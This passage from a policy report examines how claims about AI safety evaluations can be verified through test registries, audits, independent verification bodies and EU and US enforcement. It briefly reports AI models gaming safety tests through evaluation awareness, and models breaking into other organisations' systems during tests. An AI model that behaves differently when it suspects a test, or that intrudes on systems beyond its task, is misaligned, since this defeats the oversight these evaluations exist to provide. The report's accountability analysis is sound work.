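Even a complete report describes only the tests the developer chose to publish. Suppose a model must refuse at least 95% of 300 dangerous prompts, drawn at random from a very large collection. If its true refusal rate is 94%, it should fail, but it has about a 28% chance of passing by luck. A developer that runs the test five times, each with a fresh sample, has about an 81% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.72⁵). It could then publish the successful run with every detail that STREAM requires, and a reader would not know about the other runs.

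A registry makes selective reporting visible. Before testing, the developer records the model version, the test, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the threshold. The registry dates the entry and keeps the original if the developer later changes it. After testing, the developer must enter the result, whatever it is. If they don't, outsiders can at least see that it is missing.

A registered plan for Anthropic's survey of 16 employees would have helped by stating in advance whom Anthropic would contact afterwards and how it would count a missing answer. A reviewer who read the plan before the survey could also have asked for a better survey question, though registration alone would not have fixed it.

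### What registration changed in medicine

Medicine has the longest experience with this approach. In 2004, a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish a clinical trial only if its researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. A 2007 US law then required researchers to register many trials and report the results, usually within a year of finishing data collection on the main outcome.

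Registration makes researchers name a trial's main outcome in advance. Without it, a team that measures heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and deaths can present whichever happened to improve as the purpose of the study. The team can also leave a failed trial unpublished.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease, funded by one US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later, after registration had begun. Registration probably explains some of the drop, but other things changed over the same period. Better standard care, for example, makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

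Many clinical trial researchers did not follow the rules. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) compared 147 properly registered trials with the published papers and found that the main outcome differed in 31% of them. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) looked at 4,209 trials whose results were due under US law. Researchers had reported 41% on time and 64% by the time of the study, which left about 1,500 trials without reported results. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not imposed any.

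A registry can be useful even when compliance is poor. DeVito and colleagues could count the missing results only because the trials were on a public list. Nobody can do the same for AI safety tests, because no public list shows which tests developers started. SemiAnalysis counted missing disclosures but could not tell which of the 813 releases had unpublished test results.

The journals also had power over researchers who needed to publish. AI developers don't need to, so a regulator, a large customer or an insurer would have to require them to use an AI registry.

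### Existing registries for AI

*Every Eval Ever* is the largest attempt to collect AI test results. By May 2026, it held results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. Contributors convert scores from papers, public rankings and test software into a common format that records who ran the test, on what model and with what settings. Tests are added only after they are finished, so a contributor can still leave out a run with unwelcome results.

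Many of its entries also lack details a checker would need, and 98% omit which service ran the model. Another kind of problem shows up only in detailed records. When Batzner and colleagues repeated some public tests, they found that the official records for a model on one benchmark contained empty answers, which had scored zero. In their own run, the model did answer, and its scores were low but above zero.

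*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes another project that uses this database to show readers what each result leaves out. The project has a field for a link to a test's advance registration, but none of the 635 benchmarks has such a link. This is weak evidence about how often developers register tests, because the field is specific to the project and developers may not know about it.

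Governments run broader reporting systems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has a voluntary framework in which AI companies answer a questionnaire about how they manage risks. The OECD publishes their answers, which describe company practices and need not include individual test results.

The EU's AI Act provides for a database of "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. Each entry covers the system's purpose, market status and legal compliance, but not its test scores. General-purpose models such as Claude are outside the database unless someone uses one to build a high-risk system. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see.

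China's filing system comes closer to testing against a registered threshold. A company that wants to offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must assess the service's safety and file with the authorities. A 2024 technical document, which later became a national standard, sets numerical pass marks.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
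| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last two rows work together because a model that refused everything would pass the third check but fail the fourth. Everyone knows the pass marks before testing starts, so a company can't lower them after a bad result.

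Many of the risks the document covers concern political content, discrimination and breaches of commercial or personal rights, so a good score is little evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The authorities publish lists of the services they have accepted, but not the scores. A company may have failed several times before its service was listed.

Fixed pass marks also become less useful if models recognise the tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models' evaluation awareness rose within a few months from almost nothing to nearly the level of US models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario it was given was probably fictional.

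China also has voluntary testing outside the filing system. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a programme run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. Companies register their models, and CAICT tests them, issues certificates and publicises results. By registering, a company signs up for a test but does not commit to a threshold of its own.

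CAICT's older safety benchmark became narrower. Its first version, in April 2024, included tests of whether models seek power or show hostility to humanity. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the May 2025 update reported results only for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A registry should therefore also record which tests an organisation has stopped reporting. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities began building another benchmark in July 2026, which addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

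### How registries handle disputed results

*Every Eval Ever* has the clearest procedure for disputed results. Its maintainers keep both LLaMA scores as valid entries, and the recorded settings show that the testers used different harnesses. If the settings don't explain a conflict, a user can raise it publicly, and the maintainers may ask the contributors for more information or mark an entry as disputed. If an entry is clearly wrong, they label it as retracted or link it to a corrected version, but they keep it so that researchers can still see which number an earlier study used.

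The maintainers do not decide which of two methodologically valid results is right. The procedure was still untested when Batzner and colleagues described it in June 2026, because nobody had yet disputed a contribution.

Few evaluation results are reported by more than one party, so there is rarely a second score to compare. Reuel and colleagues examined 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark and found that 98.2% of them had a score from only one party. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same measure, and the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of them. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, because the threshold does not account for normal variation between runs. Even so, conflicts would probably be far more common if more people repeated the tests.

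When results conflict, the developer's report often lacks the detail needed to explain why. Reuel and colleagues found 180 combinations with scores from both the developer and an outsider. On average, outsiders recorded 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and developers recorded none.

The systems run by the OECD, the EU and China have no public process for recording that an outsider disputes a test result. A simple improvement would be to print conflicting figures together. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which NIST published, includes a place for the developer's own results and notes that the developer had reported none for the tests of whether attackers could hijack the model as an agent. STREAM requires developers to describe notable disagreements over how to interpret results, but this leaves developers to summarise their critics' views.

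A better registry entry would let each side state its result and explanation, link to the evidence, and show whether anyone had run a further test. The next person to use the number would then know it was disputed, even though the entry would not settle the dispute.

### Registration when models change quickly

Developers may object that advance registration is too slow. They test under commercial deadlines, often on several checkpoints, and they change the harness as they learn how a model behaves. A developer might have to revise its plan several times in a week, while a medical team may spend years on one trial. Thresholds can also become useless, as Anthropic found when its models reached the top of most of its autonomy tests.

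Reed and colleagues take seriously the related objection that developers may be unable to write a fixed rule in advance, because they often weigh many kinds of evidence together. They propose that companies instead register an indicative set of results that would suggest a much higher risk than expected. Companies could still change their interpretation later. McCaslin and colleagues would also allow changes if the developer acknowledges them.

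This flexibility weakens registration but leaves its main benefit intact. A developer that first says a score of 60% would be worrying and then calls 65% harmless has to explain why. It may have a good reason, such as half of the questions turning out to be faulty, but without the earlier record nobody would know to ask for one.

Speed is also less of an obstacle for automated tests, because the developer has to choose the model, prompts, budget and scoring rule before such a test can run. Test software could automatically send these choices to the registry as a dated entry, then add the result. Keita and Homan's signed experiment records could do part of this. If a plan contains secrets, the developer could publish only its hash, as with a checkpoint, and later show the plan to a reviewer, who could confirm that it had not changed.

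Exploratory testing is harder to register because experts who try to break a model's safeguards have to follow up on what they discover, and a rigid plan would make them less effective. They could still register who will attack the model, for how long, and what counts as a success. The report should include anything else they find, labeled as unplanned.

The objection is therefore stronger for open-ended work than for the repeated, automated tests behind many numerical claims. Registering those tests would take little work, and a developer that relies on such a test to call a model safe should be able to show what it planned before seeing the score.

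## Accredited auditors and verification bodies

A registry can show which tests a developer planned and what it reported, but someone, such as an auditor, still has to check that the entries match what the developer did. Unlike a tester, who runs a model to produce a score, an auditor starts with a claim the developer has already made, such as "the model refused 96% of dangerous requests, and we followed our release policy". The auditor reads records, interviews staff, may repeat some tests, and then states whether the evidence supports the claim and with how much confidence, which auditors call the level of assurance.

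### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper led by Miles Brundage, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The cost estimates are rough, and the last column applies the levels to an invented refusal rate.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could say about the refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off, and selected documents | "We found nothing that contradicts it" |
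| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, unredacted safety documents, and staff in several departments | "We repeated a sample of the company's tests and got matching results" |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | All models, training data, and internal messages about safety | "It is correct, and we know of no major undisclosed training run that would make it misleading" |
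| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Also data centres at short notice, and tamper-evident records of computer use | "It is correct even if the company tried to deceive us" |

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the developer's formal statements without checking them. The auditor can run private tests that might reveal a dangerous ability, but they don't show whether the developer ran its own test as described. At AAL-2, the auditor checks the developer's reported number by repeating some of its tests, and confirms that the tested model is the one the public uses.

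Repeating a random sample of tests exposes general sloppiness more reliably than it exposes a single false result. Suppose a developer reports 50 test results and five are wrong. An auditor who repeats ten tests chosen at random has about a 69% chance of including at least one of the five. If only one result is wrong, the chance of including it is 20%. The auditor should therefore always repeat the tests that decided whether the model was below a danger threshold, and choose the rest of the sample at random.

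*Frontier AI Auditing* rates the best practice of early 2026 as AAL-1, and lists METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at that level. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, but the rating is not a generous one, since the paper acknowledges that some other fields would not call such a review an audit. METR's later work inside Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, but METR did not set out to repeat the company's safety tests. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and considers the two highest levels infeasible for now.

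Even a correct audit can mislead people who apply its conclusion too widely. The auditor may have examined the public product while employees were using a more capable internal model with fewer restrictions. The developer may also loosen a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that each audit conclusion list the conditions it depends on and lapse when those conditions change.

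### What Illinois requires

Illinois became the first state to require audits of advanced AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the annual audit as a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 for the bill in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house.

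The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 1, 2028, each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. When the developer releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

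The developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with these duties. The auditor does not need a licence but must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the findings.

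Under the Act, the auditor determines whether the developer has "substantially complied" with rules that the developer mostly writes itself, in its own framework. The Act does not require the auditor to re-run any evaluation. If a framework promises a virology test before release, the auditor checks that the test took place and that the company used the result as promised. A developer that sets a lenient threshold and follows it can pass the audit. The law firm Akerman compares this approach to securities law, because Illinois makes companies disclose their practices without judging which models are good or bad.

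Some parts of the Act could still lead an auditor to check test results. The published summaries must include these results, so an auditor would have good reason to compare them with the original records. The same section of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and checking for such statements might justify re-running a test. But the ban exempts statements that the developer made reasonably and in good faith, so an auditor who repeated a test and got a worse result would not necessarily have found a violation.

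Limited access could also restrict what the auditor can check. The auditor is entitled to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The Act does not specify whether this includes running the model or using the developer's computers to repeat a large test. The developer may require the auditor to work at the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

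The lead auditor must sign the report, which must describe any material deviations from the requirements, the company's internal controls, the audit's methods and the auditor's conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer must also describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. The Act entitles officials to request the report only "with redactions", so they may see no more of the evidence than the public does.

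### Are there enough auditors?

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, object that the Act calls for a profession that doesn't exist. Trade groups that opposed the bill had similarly argued that the audit was premature because there were no certified auditors, established audit methods or agreed safety standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*.

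The NYU centre calls this argument weak because audits do not begin until 2028, which gives developers, regulators and auditors time to prepare. Another reply is that existing firms could do the work. In *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, says developers are widely expected to be able to use the four largest accounting firms.

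Accounting firms know how to check whether a company followed its procedures, which is most of what Illinois requires. They are less likely to know whether a tester tried hard enough to draw out a model's hacking ability, though the Act lets them hire people who do. Few people have that expertise. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that specialised nonprofits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time employees working on the safety of the most advanced AI.

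The objection is therefore weaker when auditors check procedures than when they check numbers. The first audits will probably be possible, but there will be no settled way to judge their quality. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", yet *Frontier AI Auditing* found no universally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing advanced AI. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard for organisations that audit AI management systems, is a partial starting point.

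### Independent verification organisations

Several states are trying to create the missing profession of AI auditors through independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO is a private expert body that a government licenses or approves to check whether an AI system meets set requirements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main laws and proposals.

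| Law or proposal | Status | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | A study of whether IVOs would be feasible and useful |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | A pilot with up to five approved IVOs |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | State designation for organisations that qualify as IVOs |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | A state register of AI auditors, with registration by 2029 |
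| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | A voluntary licence, which the state can revoke |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Audits twice a year by IVOs that CAISI would license |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Assessments every six months by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department |

None of the enacted IVO laws requires developers to use an IVO. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits but does not license auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that California's AB 1405 bars unregistered people and companies from conducting AI audits. A firm that audits a San Francisco developer under Illinois law may therefore eventually need to register in California, but the deadline for that register falls a year after the Illinois audits begin.

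Kalkar and colleagues want each IVO finding to apply only to a specified version of a system, with its tools and safeguards, in a specified use. If the developer updated the model, the IVO would have to review the finding. Leading laboratories release a model about every two months on average, so a finding about one version could be out of date long before the next annual audit.

An IVO would also record its questions, methods and evidence requirements before testing, much as a developer would in a registry. If a company withheld necessary evidence, the IVO could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, and the company would not pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and recommends that auditors count an unjustified refusal of access against the company.

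People also disagree about which systems IVOs should examine. The Illinois law and both federal proposals focus on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Kalkar and colleagues argue that this focus neglects more common harms and leaves employers, schools and the public without evidence about the systems they use. Under their approach, IVOs would examine a model when it screens job applicants, but perhaps not when it drafts emails. All four authors are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and a wider remit would give evaluators more work. Their argument about everyday harms is still reasonable, but with so few specialists, a wide remit could leave fewer people to check claims about weapons or hacking.

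The proposal also tries to prevent capture, in which evaluators come to serve the companies they examine. Evaluators could not assess a company in which they or close relatives held shares, and IVOs could not sell it advice on fixing the problems they found. The Illinois Act does not explicitly ban selling such advice. Evaluators would also take proficiency tests, some disguised as ordinary cases so that they would not know when someone was checking their work.

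Social ties between evaluators and company staff are harder to control, because people in the same circles often think about AI risk in similar ways. Kalkar and colleagues admit that nobody has good methods for detecting this kind of bias, and call for more research.

### Who pays and who chooses

Illinois forbids payment that depends on an audit's result, but an auditor may still want the company to hire it again. Suppose an audit costs $1 million, and an unfavourable report lowers the auditor's chance of being hired again the next year from 90% to 50%. The report would then cost the auditor an expected $400,000 in fees.

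A developer can also look for a lenient auditor. Suppose each of three auditors has an independent 40% chance of accepting a weak safety claim. A developer that could learn their views before choosing would find at least one willing to accept it 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). If someone else assigned one of the three at random, the claim would be accepted 40% of the time.

Kalkar and colleagues point to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities and could go to a competitor if they did not get the top rating. Investors relied on the ratings, many of which greatly understated the risk of subprime mortgages.

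The Transparency Coalition is more optimistic about company-paid auditors, because a firm that approves false statements can lose its reputation and its business. Its example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. But that risk did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving them. The risk might be smaller for AI auditors, because a lenient audit may never lead to an accident that exposes it.

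In finance, auditors often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their revenue as a threat to their independence. An AI auditor whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15% of its revenue, and at least 11 to keep each below 10%. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that such limits may be impractical when there are so few advanced developers, unless auditors also do other work.

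Kalkar and colleagues would instead have companies pay for evaluations without choosing the IVO. A law would make companies pay into a common fund, and an independent administrator would choose an IVO for each evaluation and pay it from the fund. A company could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not choose a replacement. US drug companies similarly pay fees that fund the government's review of their products.

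In a simpler arrangement, the company pays but a regulator can choose the expert. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already has this power over the firms it regulates. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But some insurers are trying to exclude AI harms from their policies, and an insurer that doesn't cover a risk has little reason to pay for an accurate estimate of it.

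An assigned auditor can still be careless, so both papers also propose a body to oversee auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after Enron to inspect financial auditors. An AI version could examine a sample of audits and revoke the accreditation of auditors who did poor work. It would also need protection from capture, and *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting several governments appoint its board members.

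Legal liability is another possible check on auditors, but they are usually much smaller than the companies they examine, and fear of lawsuits could discourage them from auditing the riskiest systems. The federal discussion draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This would protect honest auditors who publish bad news, but also careless ones who miss a serious danger.

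Having an independent administrator assign auditors is the most direct remedy, because the developer can then no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. But *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends no particular payment model, because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work. An administrator would also have little choice if only two or three firms were qualified.

### When two auditors disagree

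Two auditors may appear to disagree because they worked at different levels of assurance. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 96% of 2,000 dangerous requests. One auditor reads the records and finds that they support the figure. Another re-runs 400 of the requests, chosen at random, and gets 92%. If the true rate were 96%, the standard deviation for a sample that size would be only about 1 percentage point, so the 4-point gap needs an explanation. The records may be accurate while the model or its filters have since changed. In that case both auditors are right, but the developer can no longer cite the 96% for its current product.

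Other disagreements concern judgment, such as whether a threshold is reasonable or whether a departure from the framework was "material".

The Illinois Act has no procedure for resolving a dispute between a developer and its auditor, and no way to appeal an audit report. A developer that disagrees with its auditor can hire a different one the following year. If it commissioned two audits in the same year, the Act does not make clear whether it would have to publish both.

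*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends arbitration when a company and its auditor cannot agree. It also suggests that the oversight body have a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access. This would show how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. If they often differed, readers would know not to rely heavily on a single auditor's opinion.

Kalkar and colleagues propose the most detailed appeal process. An arbitrator would make binding decisions about what evidence a company must hand over. If the company disputed a technical finding, the fund administrator would appoint a panel of one or more independent verification organizations (IVOs) that had not worked on the original evaluation. Money set aside in the common fund would pay for the review, so neither the company nor the first IVO could block it.

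The panel would give an independent opinion, but the proposal does not make it binding. Any unresolved disagreement would stay on the record, and a regulator or court would decide what it meant for the product. Outsiders who thought a finding was too favourable could complain to the oversight body, which might inspect the evaluation. The proposal gives them no clear right to demand a new evaluation.

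A second auditor also needs the evidence the first one used. In Illinois, the developer can prohibit the first auditor from copying or keeping that evidence. The Act requires the developer to keep the full audit report while a model is in use and for five years afterwards, but does not explicitly require it to keep the test records behind the report.

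## Regulators, attorneys general and courts

A developer can ignore an auditor's opinion unless a law attaches consequences to it, but some public bodies can impose consequences themselves. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a developer, a state attorney general can sue one, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order one to stop making a claim. All of them can also demand internal records, so they could learn more about a disputed number than most invited evaluators. But they have to answer a legal question, such as whether the developer broke a duty or misled its customers, and they can usually do that without deciding which of two measurements is right.

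### What EU law requires developers to test

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable. Under the stricter rules, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, developers must evaluate their models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. This includes documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model cause harm. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

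Article 55 leaves open what counts as the state of the art, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies much of the detail. CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* reported in 2025 that Google and OpenAI had agreed to sign the code and Meta had refused. A developer that doesn't sign has to meet the same duties another way, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

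Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories must test the model themselves and also have qualified, independent outside evaluators test it. There are two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment. It can also skip them if it searched early and found no suitable evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. With or without outside tests, the developer draws the conclusion, and the Code does not require an outside evaluator to agree with it.

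Signatories also send the Commission a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation and more on request. Five samples would expose a fault that affects most answers but could easily miss a rarer one. If a judge model had misgraded a tenth of the answers, there would be only about a 41% chance that the five samples included at least one misgraded answer (1 − 0.9⁵).

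### From a complaint to a fine

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until August 2, 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

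Suppose a developer reports that its new model refuses 96% of dangerous requests, but a university laboratory measures 80%. The laboratory could complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. An employee who knew the developer had left out its worst runs could use the office's whistleblower tool. Mätzler adds that companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel. The Commission then decides whether to pursue the matter.

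The European Commission's scientific advisers can also raise a concern. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 independent experts, including Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn and Miles Brundage, who led *Frontier AI Auditing*. Under the Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. According to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a simple majority of members, or 31 of the 60, must also support it. An alert allows the Commission to use its powers but does not oblige it to. The panel knows far more about evaluations than most regulators' advisers, though a member whose organisation had tested the model might have a stake in the disputed result.

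The European Commission would probably begin by requesting documents. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets it demand the records that developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. In the refusal example, it could ask for the prompts, the transcripts of every run, the judge model's error rates and the identity of the tested checkpoint, which might be enough to explain the gap. The developer is responsible for incomplete, incorrect or misleading answers, even if its lawyers supplied them.

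*Article 92* allows the European Commission to test the model itself, either to check compliance when the information it requested is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then run the tests or appoint independent experts to do so.

Under the European Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, the Commission can demand that testers get every level of access the developer's own employees have. That can include the source code, the computers that host the model, and its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The developer must not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off logging so that the test questions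 do not end up in the developer's records. METR, by comparison, could not question the model involved when it investigated the break-in at Hugging Face.

Finding experts may be harder than getting access. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. This counts against many of the most experienced evaluators, because they gained their experience under such contracts, though it does not automatically exclude anyone. The developer can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert is unqualified or not independent.

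If the Commission's testers then measured 82%, there would be three numbers, and the Act has no rule for choosing between them and no procedure for correcting a system card. The Commission would instead use its result as evidence that the developer had broken a duty, for instance by testing below the state of the art or giving misleading answers. If the developer had used the best methods available at the time and the laboratory had found a better attack, there might be no breach, even though 96% was a poor guide to the danger.

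Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. It can see the documents mentioned in the findings, and outside technical experts it hires can normally read the rest of the file without redactions, except for the authorities' internal papers. Experts could therefore criticize the Commission's test before a decision, though perhaps not in public.

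The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to developers with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so an honest mistake in a carefully run test should not lead to a fine. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

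The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each formal step restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. It can act much faster in an emergency that risks serious damage, when it can keep a model off the market based on an initial finding that the developer broke the law. A Commission spokesman said at a press briefing on September 11, 2026, that the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

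### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission's only known enforcement so far has been to ask companies for information. Mätzler dates the first formal requests to August 24, 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how much access they give outside evaluators, how they act on outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of their models. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to September 1 and says those to all 30 companies also covered safety, but Euractiv's account was published on August 26 and came from an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible.

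In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, the changes the companies had made to their risk assessments, and reports of new models becoming harder to monitor. The answers could show whether a developer's tests had missed a danger, but none of these questions requires the companies to defend one score against another.

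An open letter that Uuk summarises called on the EU to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. Its signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as those about evaluation results. The letter suggests that the Commission had not publicly used its stronger powers by late November.

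Staffing is one obstacle. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. A small team can send a questionnaire to many developers, but it could not repeat many tests like Zero Energy, the simulated network that took UK AISI five months to build.

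The other obstacle is legal, because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act therefore does not cover the summer's incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reports that legal experts question how far the powers extend. The exemption is probably a weaker defence when a published evaluation result concerns a model on sale, because Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate that model and Article 91 covers the resulting records. It could matter more if the result concerned an internal model that the developer never released.

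### California's ban on misleading safety statements

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is the US law that most directly covers safety claims. It requires developers to state in their risk assessment summaries to what extent outside evaluators took part. Illinois later copied much of the law's structure, including the size thresholds, the published safety framework and the risk assessment summaries, and added an annual audit.

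Like the Illinois law, SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban also covers statements about how a developer manages that risk and, for large developers, about whether they comply with their own frameworks.

In the refusal example, California's attorney general would first have to show that the 96% refusal rate related to a catastrophic risk. A rate for questions about biological weapons would probably qualify, but one for rude jokes would not. The attorney general would also have to show that the statement was false or misleading and that the error was important. If the developer had chosen a sensible test and reported it fully, the exemption would probably protect it even if the true rate was closer to 80%. If the developer had run the test five times and published only the best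 result, it would find it much harder to argue that it had acted in good faith.

Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, but the university laboratory could send the office its evidence. The attorney general can use general investigative powers to subpoena documents and testimony. Once a lawsuit begins, each side can also demand records from the other and question witnesses under oath. SB 53 helps by requiring developers to keep for five years any information they redact from their published documents, and by protecting certain employees who report dangers. But it does not give the state a right to run the model, so officials would need the developer's agreement, a court order or the public version of the model to make their own measurement.

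A court can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a developer at the law's $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. Penalties for several violations could add up, and the company might care more about a public finding that it had misled people about a catastrophic risk than about the fines.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

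The best-known allegation under SB 53 depends on an evaluation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, *Fortune* reported. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" for hacking ability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

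OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model had both High hacking ability and the ability to work autonomously for long periods, though it admitted that the wording was ambiguous. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, based on the judgment of its own experts and on proxy tests, which measure something related to autonomy.

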